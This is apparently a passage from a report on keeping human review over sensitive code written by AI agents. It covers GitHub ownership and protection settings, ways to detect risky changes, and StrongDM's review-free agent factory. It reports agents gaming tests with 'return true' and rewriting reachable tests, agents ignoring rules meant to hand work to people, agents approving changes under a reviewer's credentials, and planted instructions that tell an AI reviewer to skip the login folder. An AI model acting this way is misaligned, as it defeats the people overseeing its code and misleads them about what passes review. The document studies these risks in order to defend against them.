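Setting up the rule starts with a CODEOWNERS file, which pairs file patterns with the people or teams responsible for them. When somebody opens a pull request that changes a matching file, GitHub requests a review from the file's owners. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, their approval is optional unless an administrator requires it.

Suppose the imaginary shop has separate folders for login, permissions and customer data. Its file could look like this:

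```
# .github/CODEOWNERS
/src/login/           @shop/security
/src/permissions/     @shop/security
/src/customer-data/   @shop/privacy
/.github/             @shop/security
/AGENTS.md            @shop/security
```

The last two lines protect the files that define the rule and the instructions for AI agents.

Small mistakes can disable this protection. If several patterns match a file, only the last one counts, so adding `*.js @shop/web` at the bottom would make the web team the owner of every JavaScript file in the login folder. GitHub skips lines with invalid syntax and assigns no owner if the named team doesn't exist. When a line lists two teams, approval from either is enough.

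GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) announces a separate setting that lets the shop require approval from both teams. The setting controls how many approvals each team must give for particular files. GitHub's example requires two reviews from the security team for changes to authentication files. A two-person security team couldn't then merge its own login changes, because GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, so the shop asks for one approval.

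### Conditions for merging

The shop makes these approvals compulsory by protecting its main branch. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes one way to do this, and GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes an alternative with more options. The shop would need these settings:

| Setting | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Require a pull request and the code owners' approval | A developer or agent putting login code straight into the main version |
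| Cancel approvals when the code changes | Someone adding code after the review |
| Require approval from someone other than the last person to push code | A reviewer adding code and approving it alone |
| Require certain automated checks, reported by a named app | A merge after a failed or faked security scan |
| Apply the rules to administrators | An administrator in a hurry skipping the review |

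Unless the shop specifies which app must report a check, any person or program with write permission can mark that check as passed, including an agent whose own code failed the scan. Branch protection also exempts administrators by default.

### Approving an agent's work

The payment card standard doesn't make clear whether a developer may review code that an agent wrote at their request. But GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that if a developer asks the Copilot cloud agent to create a pull request, their own approval won't count towards the required number. GitHub also says that the agent can't approve or merge a pull request, and that its commits list Copilot as the author and the developer as co-author.

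An agent on a developer's computer often works through that developer's account. GitHub then treats the developer as the author, so they can't approve the change. The protection is weaker when an agent from another company has its own account. GitHub may have no record of which developer wrote the prompt, so that developer's approval could count. The shop's own policy would have to forbid developers from approving changes they prompted.

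GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announces a preview feature that lets an AI reviewer's approval count towards the number a repository requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators can choose which files Copilot may approve. The shop could let Copilot approve a recoloured button and reserve the login folder for people. But a sensitive change outside the folders reserved for people could then merge without anyone reading it.

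All these settings check accounts. If a reviewer runs an agent with access to their GitHub credentials, the agent could approve a colleague's change in the reviewer's name, and the record would look the same as if the reviewer had approved it. The shop should give its agents separate credentials and keep the agents' accounts out of the reviewing teams.

### Approval before deployment

GitHub can run a program that deploys the software after each merge. To put a person in charge of this step, the shop creates an "environment" called production and names its reviewers. A deployment then goes through these steps:

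1. The deployment program starts and reaches a job that uses the production environment.
2. GitHub pauses the job and withholds the production passwords and keys stored in that environment.
3. A named reviewer approves or rejects the job.
4. If the reviewer approves, GitHub releases the passwords and the deployment continues.

According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, the shop can list up to six people or teams as required reviewers, and only one of them has to approve a deployment. The shop can also stop people from approving deployments they started. As with branch protection, administrators can bypass the approval unless the shop turns that option off. A small shop may not have access to required reviewers, because using them in a private repository requires GitHub's Enterprise plan.

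The pause protects customers only if nobody can deploy another way. If a developer's laptop holds the production password, an agent running there could change the live system without going through GitHub. The UK Government's *AI Insights*, guidance for its developers last updated in December 2025, calls direct deployment to production an unacceptable risk. It recommends strictly separating production secrets, auditing access to them, protecting the main branch, and having another person review every merge into it.

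### The example changes under the folder rule

Whether the folder rule catches a change depends on where the shop happens to keep the code. Here is one plausible arrangement, with the debugging line from the first section added:

| Change | File it edits | Required reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Add phone numbers to the customer export | `/src/customer-data/export.py` | Privacy team |
| Make reset links last longer | `/config/settings.py` | **None** |
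| Let support staff open customer accounts | `/src/support/view.py` and `/src/permissions/roles.py` | Security team |
| Recolour a button | `/src/pages/checkout.css` | None |
| Log each order while investigating a fault | `/src/orders/process.py` | **None** |

The rule misses the reset link because the link's lifetime is set in a general settings file. Adding that file to CODEOWNERS would fix this, but the security team would also have to approve every change to the shop's opening hours or currency format. It also misses the logging line because the orders folder isn't on the list, although every order contains an email address.

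This trigger catches the change to support access only because the developer edited the list of roles. If the new page had its own permission check, or none, the change would touch only the support folder and need no special review. A trigger based on edits to permission code can't detect when that code is missing, as it was in Moltbook's database.

The folder rule works well for the button change. If an agent recolours the button and also edits something in the permissions folder, GitHub requires the security team's approval, even though the pull request's title mentions only the button.

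### Other ways to detect sensitive changes

The shop could add other triggers to cover the gaps. Here is how they would handle the two changes that the folder rule missed:

| Trigger | Reset link in a settings file | Logging line in the orders folder |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on database fields | Misses it, because the number isn't personal data | Catches it only if the check knows that orders contain email addresses |
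| Scan of the changed lines | Catches it only if the scan looks for words such as "reset" | Probably misses a line that mentions only `order` |
| Tier markers inside files | Catches it if somebody marked the settings file | Catches it if somebody marked the orders file |
| AI classification | Probably catches it if the setting has a clear name | May catch it if the model looks up what an order contains |

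**Field labels.** People or software first label the database columns that hold personal data, and a check then looks for code that uses those columns. Both can make mistakes in the labelling. In *PseuDRAGON*, Hong, An and colleagues (2026) asked eight practitioners to judge 92 columns in financial tables, 32 of which identified a customer or account holder. Going by the majority judgement on each column, the practitioners found 25 of the 32 and wrongly flagged none. An AI model found 29 and also wrongly flagged none. Individual practitioners found between 19 and all 32, and some wrongly flagged many other columns.

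Some of the difficulty came from unclear column names. `CMS_NO`, for example, looked like an operational code until staff confirmed that each number belonged to one customer. The 92 columns had only 25 different names and came from one institution, so the results may not hold for a shop's database.

Checking what a column contains would help. *Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone* (2026) describes test columns named `c7` and `field_3` that held email addresses in a real format and valid card numbers, and one named `email_address` that held ordinary numbers or text. A check based on names would misclassify all of these columns.

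The trigger also has to cover the right uses of personal data. *Critical path — PII-writing endpoint*, a published review checklist, applies when a change adds a column of personal data, adds an entry to the project's inventory of such data, or creates a function that writes it. These triggers are sensible, but none would catch the phone-number export, which reads an existing column and writes nothing to the database. The shop would need another trigger for code that reads personal data.

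**Scans of the changed lines.** Bearer, a security scanner, recognises 122 types of personal data in source code. *PrivDev* (Bernbeck, Ramalho and colleagues, 2026) matched those types to standard privacy categories and asked nine people whether the less obvious matches were right. Pairs of annotators agreed 72% of the time, and some of the disagreement came from ambiguous scanner labels. The study didn't measure how much of the personal data in a codebase Bearer finds, which the shop would need to know.

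A developer could write a tier marker such as `tier: sensitive` at the top of a file, and a program could require extra approval whenever that file changes. Unlike a folder rule, the marker still applies if someone moves the file. But a new file has no marker, and an agent could delete an existing one in the same change that edits the code. The program should read the marker from the version before the change, and treat unmarked files as sensitive until somebody classifies them. How well this works would depend on how accurately people mark files, which nobody seems to have measured well.

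**AI classification.** Meta uses a risk score and an AI reviewer to decide which changes can skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the score flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause production incidents. The other 40% would go unflagged. The score predicts incidents, but a missing permission check can expose data for years without anyone recording an incident.

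Meta's automated process selects low-risk changes, so although those changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of others, this doesn't show that the AI reviews them better than people would. The AI reviewer looks for exposed secrets, but it also treats added logging as a sign that a change is safe, so it might well approve the shop's debugging line.

An AI trigger can be useful even if it identifies the wrong problem. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) describes a review that correctly classified a change as insecure but reported the wrong flaw, so fixing what it reported would have left an authorization flaw in place. That review would still have worked as a trigger because it would have brought in a person, who would then have to look beyond the reported problem.

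The shop could sensibly combine the folder rule with one or two of these triggers and require human review if any of them matches. GitHub can block a merge until a scanner passes, but the shop would probably have to write a small program that requests a particular team's approval when a scanner finds something.

### Why instructions are weaker than permissions

Many projects keep a file such as AGENTS.md that tells coding agents how to work. The shop could add a line telling agents not to edit the login folder. This takes almost no effort, but agents often don't comply.

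*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria et al., 2026) checked 2,053 instructions from such files against the commits they applied to. Agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. The shop therefore couldn't test a few instructions and assume agents were following the rest. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) reports a similar problem in a benchmark of repository policies, where most of the leading agents produced working code but followed only 51.8% to 63.8% of the policies that applied.

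Those results cover instructions of every kind, such as which commands to run. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested rules closer to a human-only rule, since some projects required an agent to refuse the work or hand it to a person. None of the four agents ever complied with either kind of rule. They opened the file containing the policy in only 12 of 347 runs, so in most runs they probably had no information about it. Even when the researchers reminded the agents of the policy or quoted it, none handed the work over. The agents used models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer ones may do better.

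Enforcing the rule outside the model improves compliance. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a tool that turns written instructions into automated checks, which raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%. It also cites an experiment in which two agents followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of their choices. If the shop moved its login code without updating AGENTS.md, an agent might avoid the old folder but edit the code in its new location.

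A permission, unlike an instruction, doesn't depend on the agent understanding the rule. GitHub lets the administrator of a private repository block commits that change listed files, except from exempted accounts. The shop could list the login and permission folders, exempt the security team and give each agent an account without that exemption. GitHub would then reject an agent's changes to those folders, whether the agent had ignored the instruction, never seen it or followed a malicious one hidden in a web page.

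The restriction would also stop other developers from editing those folders, which suits a company that reserves login code for specialists but would annoy developers at other companies. It would not stop an agent from writing a permission check in a different folder.

Instructions are still useful, since an agent that knows about the restriction can stop early and explain what it needs. They can also cover judgments that a file pattern can't, such as asking a person before logging an object that might contain personal data.

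### Protecting the files that define the rule

GitHub uses the version of CODEOWNERS in the main branch to determine who must review a change, so a pull request can't remove its own reviewers. But if nobody owns CODEOWNERS itself, an agent could remove the login folder's owner in one pull request and change the login code in the next, so the shop's example gives the whole `.github` folder to the security team.

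That folder also contains the programs that run tests and deploy the software. An edit to one could make it skip a security scan or send a production password elsewhere. By default, these programs don't run on Copilot's changes until a person clicks a button to allow it. GitHub warns that removing this step may let unreviewed code from Copilot gain write access to the repository or obtain its secrets.

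According to GitHub, Copilot reviews a pull request using instructions from the branch under review. A pull request that changes the login code could therefore also add an instruction to ignore the login folder. The shop's example gives AGENTS.md an owner for this reason, but the shop would also have to protect several other files that GitHub says Copilot reads, including CLAUDE.md and REVIEW.md.

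### Human writing remains unverified

None of these settings can prove that a person wrote the code. Blocking agents' accounts from the login folder comes closest, but a developer exempt from the block can still paste in a function from a chatbot or run an agent through their own account. GitHub can also require signed commits. A signature shows which account a commit came from and that nobody has altered it since, but Copilot signs its commits too, and they appear as "Verified". The open-source projects found that the finished code rarely shows whether a person wrote it.

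The shop could enforce the review and deployment requirements through GitHub and leave human writing as a promise between colleagues.

### How much reviewing the rule creates

Suppose the shop makes 200 changes a week, 20 of them sensitive. Reviewing a sensitive change takes a specialist 30 minutes, and dismissing a needless match takes 10. These numbers and the matches in the table are invented.

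| Trigger | Changes flagged | Sensitive changes caught | Needless matches | Sensitive changes missed | Specialists' time per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed folders | 20 (10%) | 12 | 8 | 8 | 7 hours 20 minutes |
| Folders and a scanner | 50 (25%) | 17 | 33 | 3 | 14 hours |
| Every change | 200 (100%) | 20 | 180 | 0 | 40 hours |

To see what the extra time achieves, take the first section's assumptions that 2% of sensitive changes have a serious flaw, that ordinary checks miss 25% of those flaws, and that a second reviewer misses 40% of what remains. Without specialist review, about 5.2 serious flaws would reach customers each year:

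*20 changes × 52 weeks × 2% × 25% = 5.2*

The folder rule lowers the number of flaws only to about 3.3, because 40% of sensitive changes get no specialist review and the specialists miss some flaws in the rest. Adding the scanner lowers it to about 2.5, preventing about 0.8 of a flaw for nearly 350 extra hours of work a year. That is well worth the time if a flaw costs around $4 million, as in the support-access example.

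Reviewing every change would lower the figure to 2.1, but only if the specialists stayed equally attentive when nine in ten of the changes they saw were harmless. If the extra work raised the share of flaws they missed from 40% to 50%, about 2.6 flaws would get through, slightly more than with the folders and scanner. The studies of habituation suggest that the specialists could become less attentive, but don't show by how much.

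The workload is also likely to grow. Adams and colleagues report that at Meta, the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and the lines of code in each human-submitted change roughly doubled. They attribute more than 80% of the growth to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. If the shop's volume grew by half, the folders and scanner would take 21 hours of specialists' time a week instead of 14, even if the changes got no longer. The shop would then need another specialist or a more precise trigger. It could also narrow the folder list, which would cut the hours immediately, but nobody would see the extra flaws that got through until somebody exploited them.

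## StrongDM, where people neither write nor review access-control code

As AI agents produce more code, the imaginary shop needs more specialists to review the sensitive parts. One team at StrongDM has avoided this bottleneck by giving up human review altogether. StrongDM sells software that controls which employees and programs can reach a company's servers and databases, and a human-only rule would cover some of the team's code.

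Justin McCarthy, the company's co-founder and its chief technology officer at the time, started the team on 14 July 2025 with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan. In the first hour they wrote a charter, and McCarthy considered "Hands off" its most important line. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) turns this into two rules, that people must not write code and must not review it. He says the idea began as a hunch, after a new version of Claude 3.5 in October 2024 made agents' long coding sessions tend to improve a program instead of accumulating errors.

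### What the team built

StrongDM's *Factory* lists four products from the team and describes a commitment to "zero hand-written code".

| Product | What it does | Would a human-only rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| StrongDM ID | Checks the identity of people, programs and AI agents, and decides what each may do | Yes |
| StrongDM ID Sharing | Lets chosen outsiders open shared content | Yes |
| CXDB | Stores agents' conversations and the output of their tools | Only where those contain personal data |
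| Attractor | Runs coding agents without supervision | Probably not |

CXDB has about 32,000 lines of code. The team released Attractor as three documents with no code, for readers to give to their own coding agents.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison visited the team in October 2025, when it was three months old. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes a demonstration of software that managed users' permissions across several connected services. Willison found this notable because security software is "the last thing you would expect" people to build from unreviewed AI code.

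Willison said StrongDM did "not (yet)" build its core product this way, in a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News that was copied on the site frontpage. A former customer in the same discussion vowed never to recommend StrongDM again, but customers of the core product weren't necessarily relying on unreviewed code.

### Since February 2026

StrongDM had agreed to a sale to Delinea, another access-security company, before it made the method public. MergerLinks (2026) dates the deal to 15 January. The sale closed on 5 March on undisclosed terms, according to *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (Ordman, 2026). Delinea's announcement covers StrongDM's access controls and doesn't mention the AI team's method. Willison had heard that the sale was about the core business, so the sale isn't good evidence that Delinea had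 examined and approved of the method.

Two weeks later, Delinea announced a joint system with Yubico, which makes physical security keys, that works with StrongDM ID (Yubico, 2026). Before a customer's AI agent can take a risky step, such as deploying to production, changing privileged settings or handling sensitive data, a person must approve it with a key. This would satisfy the deployment part of a human-only rule. The key proves that a particular person was present and approved the step, but not that they understood the code.

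McCarthy has since left to run Diffusion, which builds similar systems for "high-consequence settings", according to a conference profile on Sched. It is unclear whether the StrongDM team still follows its two rules under Delinea.

Readers reported minor faults at launch. In Hacker News' *Software factories and the agentic moment*, one complained that the team's website was slow on a phone, and another that pressing an arrow key to see the next picture opened a different page. Neither complaint shows whether the permission checks in StrongDM ID work. A first year without reported faults wouldn't show much either, since the alleged Optus error went unnoticed on one subdomain for about four years.

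### From a description to a finished program

The team replaced code review with a loop:

1. People describe what the software should do. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing program can be enough to start.
2. People also decide which scenarios it must handle. A scenario is a story about somebody using the software from start to finish.
3. Agents write the code.
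4. Simulated users work through the scenarios, using copies of outside services such as Slack.
5. An AI model judges whether each attempt would probably have satisfied the user.
6. The results go back to the coding agents, which revise the program until the scenarios pass and keep passing.

The team started with ordinary tests, but its agents cheated. They discovered that the line `return true` passes many narrowly written tests. In a permission check, that shortcut would be a disaster:

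```python
def may_open(staff_member, account):
    return True
```

If the shop's only test checks that a support agent can open a customer's account, this code passes even though it lets everyone open every account.

Because agents can also rewrite any tests they can reach, the team often keeps its scenarios outside the codebase, where the agents can't see them. Willison compares this to hiring an outside testing team, which is expensive but very effective.

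The result is a "satisfaction" score, the share of all attempts that would probably satisfy the user. McCarthy says the team needed such a score because much of its software contains AI agents, which can respond differently each time.

Testing against the real Slack or Okta, which manages employees' logins, would be slow and could trigger their defences against abuse. So the team had agents build working copies of Okta, Slack, Jira and three Google services. With these "digital twins", as the team calls them, it can run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous on a live service.

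### One scenario for support access

Suppose the shop used this method for the change that lets support staff open customer accounts. It manages its staff groups in Okta, and Dana is about to join the support group. One scenario could go like this:

| Step | What must happen |
|---|---|
| Dana tries to open Amara's account before joining the group | The shop refuses |
| Dana joins the group and tries again | The account opens, and the shop records who opened it |
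| Dana tries to change Amara's password | The shop refuses |
| Dana tries to open an administrator's account | The shop refuses |
| Ben, a customer, opens the web address of Dana's support page | The shop refuses |
| Dana leaves the group and reloads Amara's account | The shop refuses |

Five of the six steps check what somebody must not be able to do, so the `return true` shortcut would fail almost all of them. With the copy of Okta, the simulated Dana can join and leave the group thousands of times without affecting any real employee.

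A satisfaction score is a poor way to judge these steps. Suppose the shop runs 20 scenarios 50 times each. In 19 of them everything works, but in the last one Dana gets into an administrator's account every time. The score is 95% despite a catastrophic flaw, and it might be even higher if Dana's runs are counted as satisfying the user. For permissions, a single run that gives someone forbidden access should block the release, whatever the average. StrongDM requires its hidden scenarios to pass, but its published description doesn't explain how a score becomes a pass.

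### What thousands of runs can find

Repetition is good at finding rare faults. Suppose the shop sometimes checks Dana's group a moment too late, so that her access survives in 0.1% of attempts after she leaves. The chance that 3,000 attempts all miss the fault is:

*0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%*

A human reviewer could easily overlook a timing fault like this, while StrongDM's system could make that many attempts in about an hour. But if no scenario includes Dana leaving the group, the system will miss the fault however many times it runs.

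A company can rely less on someone imagining each bad case. The shop could list five kinds of user, four kinds of account and three actions, have a program try all 60 combinations, and require the system to refuse every one that isn't explicitly allowed. That would catch a forgotten exclusion for administrators, but not a mistake about contractors if the shop had listed them as employees.

Some flaws also leave the program's visible behaviour unchanged:

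| Flaw | Would a scenario find it? |
|---|---|
| Support staff can open administrators' accounts | Yes, if somebody tries |
| Reset links last too long | Yes, if the test moves the clock forward |
| The customer export shows phone numbers to the wrong staff | Yes, if the test downloads it as each kind of employee |
| A debugging line writes email addresses to a log | Only if the test also searches the logs |
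| The site stores passwords with a fast hash function | No, because logging in works normally |
| A secret phrase opens any account | Almost certainly not |

Someone reading the code could spot the last three. But StrongDM's *Techniques* describes treating code as opaque and judging it only by its external behavior. Taken literally, that would exclude AI reviewers as well as human ones, although a company could easily add AI review.

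A commenter on Hacker News objected that outside testers who didn't know how the code worked wouldn't think to look for attacks such as SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. That is probably too pessimistic, since testers and scanners routinely try SQL injection on code they haven't read. StrongDM also lists "adversarial use" among the inputs to its tests. The objection is stronger for flaws specific to one company's rules, because standard lists of attacks don't include them.

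The same commenter argued that if a copied service is wrong, the test results will be wrong too. Taylor, quoted by Willison, replied that the team aimed for its copies to work perfectly with the popular software libraries that connect to each real service. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* adds that the team compares each copy with the live service until it finds no more differences. This is a reasonable answer at the time of the comparison, but the copy could become inaccurate if, for example, Okta changed its service the next week.

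Chauhan acknowledges this drift in navan.dev's *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), along with the risks that a test checks the wrong thing or that an agent learns to satisfy the tests rather than the user. Chauhan favours a mixed system in which routine work goes through automatically and "the scary stuff hits a checkpoint and waits for a human". This system is much closer to the tier schemes than to the team's original rules.

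The expected-loss example assumed that a second reviewer would catch 60% of the flaws that got past the other checks, so scenarios would have to catch 60% to match that reviewer. They would need to catch only 46% to match the prompted developers who looked for the logged password in the study by Braz and colleagues. Scenarios could plausibly do better than either, but only if somebody has thought carefully about what must not happen.

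### Willison's assessment and the cost

Willison takes the method seriously but asks how skipping human review could possibly be sensible when AI models make such inhuman mistakes. Willison finds the hidden scenarios fascinating, thinks other teams can learn from them, and calls the visit a glimpse of one possible future. StrongDM invited Willison but, according to Willison, didn't sponsor the article.

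Willison's main doubt is about cost. McCarthy suggests that a team should spend at least $1,000 a day, or about $20,000 a month, on AI use for each engineer. Willison finds the method far less interesting at that price.

At $100 an hour, the same $1,000 would buy 20 half-hour human reviews, enough to cover all the shop's sensitive changes for a week in the GitHub example. The comparison is a little unfair, because StrongDM's spending also pays for writing the code and building the copied services. But a company that wants AI to write its code doesn't have to give up human review of the riskiest tenth to save money.

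### Who answers for code that nobody has read?

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that the biggest danger is that when the software fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it, even if agents write better code than people do. It raises three legal problems:

- **Liability.** If an access system fails because of an error that no person ever saw, it is unclear whether the engineers, the AI developer or the company that sold the product should answer for it.
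- **Disclosure.** A company could honestly tell customers that agents wrote the software and other agents tested it, but customers have no standard for judging whether its satisfaction score was high enough.
- **Contracts.** Software companies still use the same broad disclaimers they used when people wrote and reviewed the code.

The commentary suggests that a confident company could instead offer a warranty based on its scenarios, its scores and the accuracy of its copied services. No company had done so, partly because insurers don't know how to price the risk.

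The liability problem may be less severe than it sounds. StrongDM says that people define the scenarios and constraints, although the commentary claims that no human wrote the tests. If Dana can open an administrator's account, an investigator can ask who wrote the support-access scenarios and why they left that case out. A tool like CXDB, which keeps agents' conversations in a form that nobody can alter, could also help show how the code was written. But a log doesn't make anyone responsible for an agent's work, so the company would still need to name a person who accepts the risk.

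Chauhan's essay, published three months after the commentary, addresses the same question without mentioning the commentary. Chauhan writes that people are "still on the hook for what ships", only "one layer up". Seemann (2026), writing from outside the company, reaches a similar conclusion in *Releasing AI-generated software*. Seemann argues that an automated process only has to be better than human review, which was never foolproof, but that a court would still look for the person who signed off the release. That person would be taking responsibility for code they had never read, so they would have good reason to insist on strong evidence.

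The commentary also objects that if the same kind of AI writes and judges the code, it may miss the same flaw both times. A clear list of forbidden actions reduces this problem, because an ordinary program can check without AI whether the shop refused Dana's request. The list doesn't help if an AI model also wrote it. A company that abandons code review could therefore require people to write the scenarios for login and permission code, and other people to review them.

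### The UK's National Cyber Security Centre

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on computer security, neither endorses unreviewed AI code nor asks for a human-only rule. It set out its position in NCSC's *Vibe check*, a March 2026 blog post on "vibe coding", which means making software with AI and little human input. Dave Chismon wrote in the post that AI-generated code posed "intolerable" risks for many organisations but offered "glimpses of a new paradigm", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*.

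The NCSC sees promise in AI coding tools because software written by people is already so insecure. ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* cites the agency's finding that defects per line of code have stayed roughly constant while the amount of code in systems doubles every 42 months. If both trends hold, total defects double every 42 months too. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, told a security conference that disrupting this was "a huge opportunity" if AI tools could avoid spreading the same flaws.

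Chismon proposed six safeguards. Here is what they might mean for the shop's support-access feature:

| Safeguard | Example at the shop |
|---|---|
| AI tools that write secure code by default | The model excludes administrators' accounts without a reminder |
| Proof of a model's origin | The shop can check that nobody tampered with the model to plant backdoors |
| AI review of all code, including code by people | A model reads the permission check and looks for gaps |
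| Fixed rules that limit what code can do | The database never gives an administrator's account to the support page |
| Hosting platforms that contain bad code | An attacker who takes over the support page can't reach the payment system |
| Automated upkeep | AI updates the tests and documentation and bombards the page with random input |

None of these requires a person to write or read the code. The fixed rules best address the weakness of scenarios because they can block misuse that nobody specifically predicted. If the database gives the support page only names and orders, no flaw in the page can expose passwords. StrongDM's main product provides this kind of control. In an example on the company's website, the product blocks a command that would delete a table of users.

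The "intolerable" judgment came in March, and much stronger models have appeared since. It applied to many organisations, not all. A company that can test and contain its code thoroughly might reasonably accept a risk that a smaller company shouldn't. The NCSC didn't claim its list was complete, and conceded that "no one yet knows exactly" which safeguards would make such software safer, as The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks* reports.

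### Evidence that would show the method works

StrongDM's published account describes the method but gives no figures for the flaws it catches or misses. One critic on Hacker News complained that everyone in this field was building similar tools with "zero quantitative benchmarks". PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* notes that only a few companies have written publicly about working entirely without human review.

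A fair test would plant the same security flaws in copies of a realistic application and compare three ways of finding them. In the first, qualified people would review the code, knowing that security mattered. In the second, a StrongDM-style system would run scenarios written by people who didn't know what the flaws were. The third would combine both. Many of the flaws should be missing checks, since reviewers often overlook those and scenario writers may forget them too.

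The test would need a lot of flaws. If the reviewers caught 46% and the scenarios caught 60%, the difference could easily be luck with 50 flaws, but probably not with 200. The researchers should also report false alarms, costs and the most serious flaws that each method missed, because a method that catches more flaws overall could still miss the ones that expose every customer.

Results from real use would help too. Delinea could pay independent testers to attack StrongDM ID and publish what they found, including how many flaws its scenarios had missed. Customers would learn more if the same testers also spent as long attacking a similar product whose developers review the code.
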